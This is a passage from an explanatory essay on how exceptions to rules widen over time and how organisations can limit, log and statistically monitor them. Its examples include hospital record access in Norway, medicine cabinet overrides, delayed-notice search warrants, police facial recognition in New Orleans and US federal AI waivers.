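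On balance, this widening looks justified. The original purpose was to keep people out of waiting rooms during a pandemic, and the permanent purpose is access to care. Congress had also provided for a special registration in 2008, so the DEA was completing an old plan. But the DEA acted in the wrong order. Pharmacies don't have to report data on these prescriptions until 2028, and doctors don't have to until 2032. The DEA could have made reporting a condition of an earlier extension and used the data to write the permanent rule.

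Patients' dependence on a permission is a weaker reason to extend it than it seems, because every extension makes more patients dependent. A patient who started treatment in 2026 depended on a permission that had continued after the emergency ended. The patient did nothing wrong, but people can make the same argument at every deadline, whether or not the permission is safe. One solution is to stop admitting new patients before the end date while letting existing ones continue for longer. The DEA tried this in 2023 by giving doctors an extra year for patients they already had, but the next extension let new patients in again.

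### Aircraft that may fly with broken parts

Airlines routinely use exceptions that regulators have designed to expire. An aircraft can fly safely with some parts broken if, for example, a duplicate is working or the crew avoids icy weather. The airline's minimum equipment list names those parts and the conditions for flying without them. It can't be more permissive than the master list that the regulator has approved for the aircraft type. Each part belongs to one of four categories that set the deadline for repairing it, and the time starts counting the day after somebody finds the fault.

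| Category | Time allowed for repair | Longest extension under European Union rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated separately for each part | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of 10 days |
| D | 120 days | One, of 120 days |

An airline in the European Union can grant itself an extension only under a procedure that its regulator has approved, and only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair. It must tell the regulator and have a plan to fix the part as soon as possible. It may not treat extensions as a normal way to manage repairs. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same day limits for categories B to D, but does not let airlines extend category D repairs themselves.

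If the part is still broken at the deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground. This costs the airline money every day, so its managers have a reason to order the spare part early.

There is little public evidence of how often airlines meet these deadlines, but an inspector can look for late repairs by comparing dates in the aircraft's technical log. A deadline also doesn't make up for a wrong diagnosis. Before a Spanair jet crashed in Madrid in 2008, killing 154 people, mechanics had disconnected a malfunctioning probe heater and cleared the aircraft to fly under its list. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the warning that should have alerted them did not sound. The same relay served the heater and the warning, so the fault may have been in the relay rather than in the heater that the exception covered, although investigators could not prove that the relay had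 failed.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who decides on renewal | Limit on renewals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British terrorism powers | Parliament, at the government's request | None in practice | Permanent and broader after 26 years |
| Patriot Act sections | Congress | None | Tightened, then lapsed in a deadlock |
| US national emergencies | The president, who uses the powers | None | Some renewed for decades |
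| Remote prescribing | Two government agencies | None | Permanent, with new conditions |
| Aircraft faults | The airline, under strict rules | One at most | Repair or grounding |

All five exceptions end if nobody acts, so automatic lapse can't explain why their results differ. Independent approval doesn't fully explain it either, because Parliament was independent of the police and kept renewing, while airlines approve their own extensions. The aircraft rules differ because they firmly limit renewals and set a test for granting one. They also cover problems that somebody can fix, such as a broken heater that a mechanic can replace in ten days, whereas no one can promise to end terrorism by a certain date. When nobody can foresee a fix for the problem behind an exception, a short waiver is probably unsuitable, and the organisation should consider changing its main rule.

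### A 30-day AI waiver with one renewal

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to draft letters to tenants, and an employee must check each one before it goes out. In late February a flood damages hundreds of homes, and the number of letters triples. The office asks to send letters about repair appointments unchecked while it brings in temporary staff. Its director could grant a waiver on these terms:

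1. The waiver covers only letters that give the date and time of a repair. It starts on 1 March and ends on 30 March, or earlier if the office has checked every waiting letter by the end of three working days in a row.
2. The director's deputy for tenant services, who does not manage the office, may renew it once, until 29 April at the latest. If the deputy does not reply, it ends.
3. A renewal request must show how many letters went out unchecked, how many serious errors an employee found in a random sample of 300, and what event outside the office's control has delayed the temporary staff.
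4. From the end date, the software blocks any unchecked letter, including those already drafted.
5. The office may not receive another waiver for the same shortage within six months.

If the employee finds no serious errors in the sample of 300 letters, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1%. The deputy should decide in advance what rate would be too high, because an office with a backlog can find any result acceptable.

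The third term works like the aviation test. The office would qualify if a recruitment agency had promised two people for 15 March and then cancelled, but not if the office had never contacted an agency, because the backlog would then be its own responsibility. The fifth term prevents the office from getting around the limit of one renewal by asking for a "new" waiver on 30 April.

Ending the waiver will be hardest if the office is still short of staff on 29 April. It will delay some appointments, and tenants will suffer for the office's failure, as Khurana's patients would have suffered for the DEA's. The director should therefore plan in March for the waiver to end. Staff could telephone tenants who need urgent repairs and let routine letters wait. If the unchecked letters were as accurate as the checked ones, the director can propose a permanent exemption for appointment letters. That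 proposal should go through the same process as any other policy change, and the waiver should still end on time while the proposal is under review.

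## Recording and counting each use

The housing office's deputy director can judge a renewal request only if someone has counted the letters that went out unchecked. Exception rates, staffing floors and renewal limits also depend on recording each use when it happens, because people can seldom reconstruct it afterwards.

### What each record should hold

A good record lets someone who wasn't there decide whether the trigger held. For a hospital's translation app, it might look like this:

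| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 3:12 a.m. to 3:21 a.m. |
| User | The nurse's own login |
| Trigger claimed | No interpreter answered, and the patient had chest pain |
| Evidence | Reference numbers of two unanswered calls |
| Approval | Not required; the nurse told the ward manager at 3:25 a.m. |
| Outcome | An interpreter went over the conversation at 6:40 a.m. and corrected one allergy |

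The hospital also needs the number of eligible cases in the same period. It should get that number from a system that runs whether or not anyone uses the exception, such as patient registration. Software can fill in the time, the user and the call references, so the nurse only has to enter the trigger and the outcome. If an AI agent uses an exception, the platform it runs on should write the record, so that a reviewer can check the agent's own account against it.

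Each record should also identify the version of the clause that applied. Otherwise, a reviewer may judge an earlier use by the current wording. A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, calls for audit trails of health records to refer to the relevant policies.

One permission can cover many actions, so the log should also state its limits. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that each emergency access to a health record produce a signed token stating what the user may see and for how long, and that the record system enforce both limits. A programmer's standing permission for a coding agent needs similarly recorded and enforced limits, because a log of permissions would show one entry for what might be thousands of commands.

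### Emergency access to patient records in Norway

Hospitals have kept computer logs of exceptions for at least twenty years. The AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes the "break the glass" function that many of them use. Before opening a protected record, the user must confirm their identity again and give a specific reason. Security staff monitor each use.

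Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff could normally open only the records of patients in their own part of the hospital, but the system allowed two exceptions. Staff could open other patients' records by giving a reason, or they could use a separate emergency function with stronger safeguards, such as retyping a password. The researchers concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to be exceptional.

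Published accounts of the figures differ. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports that staff at eight hospitals used the general exception for 17% of record openings in one month. *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007) put the share at about 25% after the conference talk, and noted that the uses clustered in certain wards. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that appear to come from the same logs, with about 45% of users having relied on exceptions to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

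The general exception had become routine. Staff used it, the easier of the two, for at least one opening in six. According to Hystad, they used the emergency function only 67 times in the month. A manager who counted only emergencies would have wrongly concluded that the hospitals had exceptions under control.

One month of data can't show that use had grown. The general exception may have been common from the day the hospitals installed the system, because the access rules followed departments while patients moved between them. Hystad also cites a 2008 study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where the same kind of exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents. The two studies suggest steady, heavy use, though they cover different hospitals and may have counted differently.

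### Why nobody could check the log

If 50,000 records were opened under exceptions in a month, the log held at least 50,000 entries. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each entry would need almost 1,700 hours to check that month's log, which is roughly a year's work for one person.

The reasons in the log didn't help reviewers much. Many were stock phrases from a menu, which take a second to choose and fit almost any case. A reviewer who reads "follow-up work" can't tell whether a doctor was checking a test result or looking up a neighbour. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent users of the exception did not choose their reason deliberately.

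The same problems remained years later. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, an investigation by Norway's national auditor, tested the systems of four large hospital trusts in 2014. Staff said the preset reasons fitted their work badly, and the software accepted any word or even a single character as a reason. Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million look-ups a year. The University Hospital of North Norway had carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it did about ten a year. None of the four checked systematically for misuse on its own initiative, but Helse Bergen did review its log of emergency uses every month, which is practical when there are few.

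Reviewers could not see that other entries were misleading. In three of the four departments the auditor tested in Oslo, staff had lent each other their logins, so the name in the log might be wrong. In North Norway, when one employee used the general exception, the patient's record opened to other staff for 24 hours, and their look-ups counted as normal access.

Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted reading a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another improper reason. *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, a report by Norway's health inspectorate, Helsetilsynet, on two large trusts in 2006, found that staff who snooped were unlikely to be caught.

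Logging can also deter people from proper uses. In the same survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the log had stopped them in this way. Hystad's panel of users complained that using the exception made them feel they were doing something illegal. A hospital that wants accurate records should therefore tell staff which uses it considers normal and what its reviewers look for.

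### What the informative reasons revealed

Some staff had typed real explanations, and these were useful for a different purpose. Rostad and Edsberg could see from them which legitimate tasks the ordinary access rules had failed to cover. Hystad lists six categories that Rostad proposed adding to the menu:

- referrals from doctors;
- requests from other hospitals or health workers;
- questions from patients or relatives;
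- requests from insurers, lawyers and other outside bodies;
- outpatient visits;
- patients who were physically on the ward but whom staff had registered wrongly.

None of these is an emergency. The last is a data-entry error, and a hospital that corrected its registrations would need fewer exceptions without changing anyone's access rights.

A later log shows the same pattern. Sørlandet Hospital, in southern Norway, used a different record system that already had menu choices for the first four of these categories. In August and September 2013, its staff used exceptions 33,577 times.

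| Reason chosen | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Request from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Question from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| Other | 4,323 | 13% |

The hospital's 588 secretaries averaged about 20 uses each and together accounted for roughly a third of the total, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. Much of this was office work that had to be done every day. A better menu had made the exceptions easier to understand, but staff still needed exceptions to do the work. To reduce them, the hospital would have to change the main rule, for example by giving a secretary access to a record when an insurer's request arrives and ending it when the reply goes out. *Access Control in Healthcare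 Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, similarly concluded that access should follow the process of care.

Sørlandet had introduced a system of this kind in October 2012, tying access to treatment decisions. Its users still ranked the lack of suitable automatic access as their biggest problem. The count of 33,577 doesn't show whether the change helped, because judging that would require the total number of look-ups and a comparable figure from before it.

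### Using software to choose which entries to read

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes that software look in the hospital's data for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. A reviewer could then concentrate on entries with no explanation. The explanations would also help patients understand who had read their records and reduce the work of investigating complaints.

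Hystad describes a related method that Oslo University Hospital tried. Software scored about 7.3 million look-ups against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 look-ups especially high scores, and the hospital passed 29 to managers for follow-up. That number was manageable, but the 29 were only possible cases of misuse. To estimate how much misuse the software had missed, the hospital would have to sample low-scoring entries.

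Yeng and colleagues tested several machine-learning methods on simulated logs. 99.8% of the entries that the best method flagged as malicious really were. That figure depends partly on how common misuse is, which the researchers set themselves, so the methods could do much worse on real logs.

### Overriding a medicine cabinet

Many hospital wards keep drugs in computer-controlled cabinets. A nurse can normally take out a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. An override lets the nurse take it sooner, because a patient in danger may not be able to wait.

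Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that staff in one children's emergency department frequently used overrides when nobody needed the drug immediately. If this happens in an emergency department, where urgent cases are common, a low override rate elsewhere does not prove that the overrides were necessary.

*Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, a study of a Saudi hospital, notes that there is no national standard for an acceptable override rate. A single standard would be hard to set, because an intensive care unit has more emergencies than a rehabilitation ward. Hospitals also differ in what they count. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* points out that some cabinets are not connected to pharmacists' reviews. Taking a drug from one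 of these looks like an override in the data, although there was no review for the nurse to bypass.

Hospitals have tried to make overrides rarer or safer. Kowiatek, Weber and Skledar (2006), in *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices*, counted which drugs staff took by override, then had an expert panel revise the list of drugs available that way, which narrows the exception. The hospital system that American Nurse describes made nurses type five characters of a drug's name before the cabinet showed any matches. This makes it harder to pick the wrong drug but does not make unnecessary overrides less likely.

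A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows why hospitals need both kinds of measure. According to Florida Board of Governors Self-Insurance Programs (2022), Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient recovering from bleeding around the brain, was due for a scan on 26 December 2017. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed, and a pharmacist approved it within minutes. Ten minutes later the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, could not find the order in the cabinet and used an override. She typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. She gave it to Murphey and left without monitoring her, and Murphey died the next day.

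Vaught made serious mistakes, including not checking the name on the vial, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. But overrides had also become an ordinary way to get drugs. The Rheumatologist reports that Vanderbilt's recently changed ordering system had trouble communicating with the pharmacy's, and that nurses had instructions to use overrides to get around the problem. KFF Health News reported testimony from a state investigator that appeared to support the defence's argument that hospital failures had made the error possible.

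ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* lists some of those failures, including that a nurse could reach a paralysing drug by override after typing two letters. The cabinet also could not search brand and generic names together. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices had seen many of the same weaknesses elsewhere, according to its *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

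An override is meant for getting a drug before a pharmacist can review the order, but in this case the pharmacist had already approved the right drug. If each override record had included the status of the order, a reviewer could have separated real emergencies from software faults. Counting overrides by drug would also help, because one override for a paralysing drug may deserve more attention than a hundred for painkillers, and a combined total would not show it.

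### A control chart with a fixed baseline

A reviewer also needs a way to tell real growth from chance. The engineer Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s, to monitor factory production. The reviewer plots the exception rate each month and investigates if it rises above a limit:

limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline rate and n is the number of eligible cases in the month. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. With a baseline of 2% and 1,000 cases a month, the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The limit is therefore about 3.3%, and 34 uses in a month would be a signal.

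Suppose the rate starts at 2% in month 1 and grows by a tenth every month. Ignoring random variation, it reaches 3.2% in month 6 and crosses the limit in month 7, at 3.5%.

A manager might prefer to recalculate the baseline each month from the previous three months, to keep the chart up to date. The following table compares the two methods, assuming a steady rate of 2% before month 1.

| Month | Exception rate | Fixed limit | Average of previous three months | Moving limit |
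|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 13 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 19 | 11.1% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 25 | 19.7% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| 26 | 21.7% | 3.3% | 18.0% | 21.6% |

The moving baseline doesn't produce a signal until month 26, when staff are using the exception in nearly 22% of cases. From month 7 to month 25, they would have used it about 1,800 times.

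The delay happens because the baseline soon includes each month's growth. Once growth is under way, the average of the previous three months stays at about 83% of the current rate, so the reviewer sees a gap of only 17%, however far the rate has moved from 2%. At low rates, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The gap eventually crosses the limit because its absolute size grows in proportion to the rate, while the allowance for chance grows more slowly.

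Slower growth is even harder to detect with a moving baseline. If the rate rose by 5% a month, a fixed baseline would give a signal in month 12, but a moving baseline would not do so until month 68, when staff would be using the exception in more than half of all cases. NASA's managers in effect used a moving baseline for O-ring damage.

A fixed baseline must come from a period when the exception was working as intended. If the Norwegian hospitals had started a chart at 17%, it would have signaled no problem while the rate stayed there. The reviewer should check a sample of uses from the baseline months before relying on the baseline. Nobody should change it later without giving a reason and getting approval, because a new baseline can hide growth as effectively as a new definition of "emergency".

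### False alarms and small numbers

If the true rate stays at 2%, about one month in 400 will have 34 or more uses by chance. A hospital that charts 50 departments of this size should therefore expect one or two false alarms a year. A reviewer who treats every signal as misconduct will soon lose the staff's cooperation, so reviewers should look at the records first.

Chance can also trigger an alarm early. In the example of 10% monthly growth, the moving chart would probably show an isolated alarm by chance well before month 26. But the next month's rate would usually fall below the limit again, and a busy manager could easily dismiss the alarm as a fluke. With the fixed baseline, the rate would usually stay above the limit from month 7 onwards, which is much harder to dismiss.

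Other false alarms come from changes in what the hospital counts. If it installs ten medicine cabinets that have no link to the pharmacy, recorded overrides will jump even though nurses are bypassing no more reviews than before. The reviewer can avoid this by charting those cabinets separately. A rise in overrides caused by Vanderbilt's software problems would not have been a false alarm, because each override would still have removed a real check.

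Charts work badly when there are few cases. In a clinic with 50 eligible cases a month and the same 2% baseline, the limit is about 8%, so four uses in a month produce a signal. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the clinic would have only about a 14% chance of a signal in any month. It could combine its figures with those of similar clinics, but a sharp rise at one clinic might not show in the total. For something as rare as a weapons waiver, reviewers should read every record instead of drawing a chart.

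### Uses that nobody records

Staff can easily keep the rate low by not recording uses, and they may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because an emergency is a bad time to fill in a form. A sudden fall in the rate is therefore worth investigating too. In the example with 1,000 cases and a 2% baseline, the lower limit is about 0.7%, so after a month with six uses or fewer, someone should check whether the exception has become less necessary or staff have stopped recording it.

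The best way to check the count is to sample cases where staff recorded no exception. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 appointments needing an interpreter and recorded 20 uses of its translation app. A reviewer picks 300 of the other 980 at random and compares them with the interpreters' invoices and the app's own usage log. If staff used the app without recording it in six of the 300, or 2%, there were probably about 20 unrecorded uses among the 980. The true exception rate would then be about 4%, twice the recorded rate. With a sample of this size, the number of unrecorded uses could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 42, but even 7 would mean the recorded count was too low.

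Medicine cabinets allow a more automatic comparison, because every withdrawal should correspond to a doctor's order. Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides* describes a dashboard that links overrides to orders across five hospitals. The targets were to link 40% of overrides by the end of one quarter, 50% by the end of the next, and 75% from the 2023 fiscal year onwards. An override without a link isn't necessarily improper, since the doctor may have given a spoken order that nobody entered. Even at the final target, a quarter of overrides would have no order that a reviewer could easily find.

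### Uses under another name

Staff can also record a use accurately but put it in the wrong category. Sørlandet's log would be open to this, because the most common reason, "internal control or quality assurance", could cover almost anything. The hospital may really have done that much quality assurance, but its users ranked being able to choose a wrong reason as one of their three biggest problems. Mislabelling is more serious when it removes a case from the count altogether, as when staff classify it under a standing exemption.

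To detect mislabeled cases, someone can remove the labels from a random sample and ask a second person to classify the cases from the underlying files. The sample must include exempt cases as well as recorded exceptions. It should also include some cases that plainly belong in each category, to check that the second person understands the definitions.

The hospital that exempted discharge instructions recorded 8 uses of the app in its 800 remaining cases, a rate of 1%. Suppose it classified another 200 cases as discharge instructions. A reviewer reads the notes for 100 of these and finds that staff used the app to explain a new diagnosis in 12. That suggests about 24 of the 200 cases were wrongly labelled. Moving them back into the count gives 32 uses in 824 cases, or 3.9%. On a chart with a 2% baseline, the reported rate would have looked like an improvement, but the corrected rate is above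 the limit.

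## Acting on the count and reporting it to outsiders

When a control chart shows that people are using an exception more often, the organisation can enforce the trigger, remove the cause of the extra uses, or openly change the main rule after gathering new evidence that the practice is safe. The chart cannot show which response fits, but the records of individual uses usually can.

### Choosing a response

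Suppose a hospital's staff normally use its translation app in 20 of every 1,000 appointments that need an interpreter, but one month they use it in 50. A reviewer compares all 50 uses with the interpreters' call records.

If an interpreter was free in 30 of the 50 cases, staff are reading the clause loosely, and the hospital should enforce the trigger. It could make the app ask for the reference number of an unanswered call before opening, with a button to skip this step when a patient is in danger. That would probably work better than an email reminder, because staff would see it when deciding whether to use the app.

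If no interpreter was free in 48 of the 50 cases, staff were mostly following the rule, and stricter enforcement would achieve little. The reviewer should find out why interpreters were so often unavailable. If the hospital had cut its team of night interpreters, it should hire more or pay for an outside telephone service.

The main rule may be too strict if most of the 50 uses were for one simple task, such as telling patients where to wait. Before changing it, the hospital needs a test designed to find mistakes, since a lack of complaints proves little. The hospital could decide what error rate it would accept, then have interpreters check recordings of several hundred such conversations in the languages its patients speak. If it changes the rule, it should publish the old and new wording together and, for a year, report what the exception rate would have been under the old rule.

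Managers may prefer enforcement even when it is the wrong response, because hiring costs money and testing takes time. If they reprimand nurses for using the app when no interpreter is on duty, the nurses may stop recording its use. The reviewer should therefore rule out a shortage of interpreters before anyone blames the staff.

### A rate at which use stops

The hospital should also set in advance a rate at which use stops until a named person makes a decision. Otherwise, managers who are used to 5% will find it easy to accept 6%.

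The comparison of benefit and harm used to decide whether to allow an exception can also be used to set the stop rate. Suppose the trigger really holds in 2% of cases, staff use the app in all of them, and one justified use does twice as much good as one unjustified use does harm. The harm then cancels out the benefit when unjustified uses reach 4% of cases. Adding the 2% of justified uses gives a stop rate of 6%, or 60 uses in 1,000 cases. In the earlier example of 10% monthly growth, the control chart signalled in month 7 and the rate passed 6% in month 13, so the hospital would have six months to fix the problem before the stop took effect.

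More real emergencies could also push the rate above 6%, but someone then has to show this before ordinary use can resume.

In a hospital, "stop" could mean that a senior nurse must approve each use unless the patient is in immediate danger, because a patient who is struggling to breathe can't be left without any way to communicate. A company could more fully suspend an AI agent's permission to act alone if its engineers can do the work in the meantime.

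A stop rate also gives staff a reason to leave uses out of the log, especially near the end of a month that already has 58 uses. The hospital should therefore compare the stop rate with the rate of use after correcting for unrecorded uses.

### Secret searches and the reports on them

Publishing a count does not mean anyone will act on it. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 authorised American courts to issue delayed-notice warrants, which let investigators search a place in secret and tell the occupant later. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) describes how officials argued that these warrants were critical for preventing terrorism, but also that the law merely confirmed a practice courts had already approved. James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, said investigators should use such searches only "when it really, really matters".

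Senator Russell Feingold later proposed an end date for the power, a seven-day limit on the delay, and a public report on its use. Congress accepted only the report. Since 2006, judges have had to report each warrant to the courts' administrative office, which sends Congress a yearly summary.

| Fiscal year | Warrants granted | Share for drug cases | Share for terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 (March to September) | 87 | 75% | 0% |
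| 2007 | 419 | 72% | 1.4% |
| 2012 | 5,601 | About 80% | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 16,914 | 72% | 5% at most |

The last row comes from U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Its summary gives no figure for terrorism, but the second and third most common categories, fraud and weapons offences, accounted for only 6% and 5% of warrants. Judges refused 73 of 16,987 requests for warrants and 4 of 9,328 requests to extend the delay.

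Mark Jaycox of EFF argued in 2014 that these warrants had become "an everyday investigative tool" instead of one for exceptional circumstances. Common Dreams (2014) reported his analysis of the 2013 figures, in which 51 of 11,129 requests, about 0.5%, concerned terrorism. The 11,129 figure probably includes extensions, because warrants and extensions together came to 10,183 the year before.

The low share for terrorism is weak evidence of widening, because the law never confined the warrants to terrorism, even though officials had used it as their example when promoting them. The U.S. Code allows the warrants for evidence of any federal "criminal offense", which Representative Jerrold Nadler objected to before the Act passed. Drug cases already made up three-quarters of the warrants in the first months of reporting, so the figures don't show investigators moving from terrorism cases to drug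 cases.

A more reasonable objection is that use has grown far beyond what "rarely" suggests, but even this is uncertain. Witmer-Rich points out that the total mixes secret searches of homes with secret tracking of phones and cars and searches of email. Investigators had previously carried out some of this surveillance without warrants, so part of the increase may come from judges supervising more of it. Congress could not learn from the reports how often agents secretly entered homes and businesses, which is what it had wanted to know. Witmer-Rich proposed amending the reporting requirement to fix this, but the 2023 summary still divides the warrants by offence and length of delay, not by kind of search.

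The reports did give critics some evidence. In 2009 the Senate Judiciary Committee cited the small number of terrorism cases when it approved a bill to cut the standard delay from 30 days to seven, but Congress kept the 30-day standard. The reporting law did not require Congress to respond to the figures, and it set no number of warrants that would trigger a review.

Published counts can also fall. Police in Minnesota requested 89 warrants in 2023 to enter homes without knocking, but only 19 in 2024, according to *Minn. Sees Sharp Decline in Police No-Knock Warrants in 2024* (2025). The drop followed policy changes made after Minneapolis police killed Amir Locke during a no-knock raid in 2022. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota police executed 78% fewer no-knock warrants in Minnesota last year* (2025) adds that many agencies had stopped requesting them. The yearly report showed the drop,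 but the public reaction to Locke's death and the new policies are more likely to have caused it.

### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

A report is even less useful if it leaves out the uses that matter. In 2022 the New Orleans city council passed an ordinance that let police use facial recognition to investigate certain crimes. The magazine Bolts calls this permission a "last resort", and Agaro (2025), writing for the privacy group EPIC, says it covered searches in specific cases of violent crime.

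From early 2023, however, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit group with more than 200 cameras around the city. Its software compared the faces of passers-by with the group's watchlist, and an app sent possible matches to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement in May 2025 and reported that the police department had left these cases out of its required reports to the council. The alerts had played a part in dozens of arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

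The ordinance was written for an officer who has an unsolved case and tries other methods first. A live system scans everyone before any officer has decided whether to try other methods, so it can't be a last resort. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, told Michigan Public (2025) that the law did not allow live facial recognition by an outside organisation. Bryan Lagarde, who runs Project NOLA, said he had been open about the technology from the start. Even if he was, that did not replace a report from the police to the council.

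The department paused the alerts in April 2025, while the Post was asking about their legality (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network*, 2025). According to Newser, Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said a captain had raised the problem and she had stopped the alerts while she checked the rules. The newspaper had begun requesting records about two months before the pause, so outside pressure may have mattered as much as the captain's warning.

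The council then considered Ordinance 35,137, which would have changed the main rule to authorise live facial recognition. Supporters could point to the technology's use in the searches after the New Year's attack and a jailbreak in 2025. The council postponed its vote to 11 September 2025, and it is unclear whether it ever adopted the proposal.

An open change would at least have let residents argue about the rule, but the council would have needed better evidence than a list of arrests. Such a list leaves out most false alerts, because officers usually let a person go once they notice the mistake. They don't always notice it, as in the case the ACLU cites of Randal Reid, whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. To judge the system, the council would have needed to know how many alerts there were, how many were wrong, and how often officers stopped someone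 because of an alert.

A reviewer would have struggled to find the alerts from police files alone. If alerts had contributed to 50 of 20,000 arrests, a random sample of 300 arrests would have had only about a 53% chance of including any of them, and the arrest report might not have mentioned the alert. It would have been easier to ask Project NOLA which phones received alerts and compare its list with the department's reports to the council. Any organisation that uses an outside company's AI system should write access to such records into the contract, but New Orleans had no formal contract with Project NOLA.

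In August 2026 the New Orleans council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The reports will have the same weakness if they omit information that police receive from other people's drones.

### Waivers and extensions for federal AI

The US government publishes more about its AI exceptions than most organisations do. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and apply safeguards to the riskier ones. Under its 2024 rules, if an AI system affected people's rights or safety and lacked the required safeguards after 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using it unless they had an extension or a waiver.

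OMB had to approve each extension, which lasted at most a year. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) explains that OMB considered why the agency had missed the deadline, how it would reduce the risks in the meantime, and whether switching off the system would interrupt important services. By 16 December, 206 of the 227 systems that needed safeguards, or 91%, had received an extension.

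That figure covers only the first two weeks after the deadline, so it may overstate how routine the exception was. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 351 such systems by 23 January 2025. If OMB had granted no more extensions by then, the share would have been 59%. Systems with extensions could also have safeguards. Agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these systems by mid-December, according to the CIO Council, so at least 70% must have had both an assessment and an extension.

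The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. The new category is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as someone's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test these systems, assess their effects, provide human oversight and meet several other requirements, or stop using them.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system. One ground for a waiver, quoted in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, is that the requirement would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". "Unacceptable" and "critical" are open to interpretation, and the agency that wants to use the system makes the decision. But a waiver must be based on that system's circumstances, and agencies must publish it with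 a justification, as the law firm Hunton notes. The National Archives promises to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review.

Few waivers have appeared. FedScoop described one, in which the Department of Energy waived an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so the requirement it waived apparently did not apply.

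Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In April 2026 the Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Agencies across the government put 110 uses in a new category for systems that would normally count as high-impact but that they had determined were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

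| Count | December 2024 | January 2025 | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI uses listed | Over 1,700 | 2,133 | About 3,600 |
| Uses that need safeguards | 227 | 351 | About 430 |
| Share that need safeguards | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| Presumed high-impact, but ruled not to be | No such category | No such category | 110 |

If those 110 uses had counted as high-impact, the share in the 2025 inventory would have been about 15%. Part of the remaining difference comes from NASA, which listed 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to include research. Agencies may have been right to exclude some of the 110, since an office assistant that drafts emails doesn't decide who gets benefits. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge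 when a person decides with the help of AI. She said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

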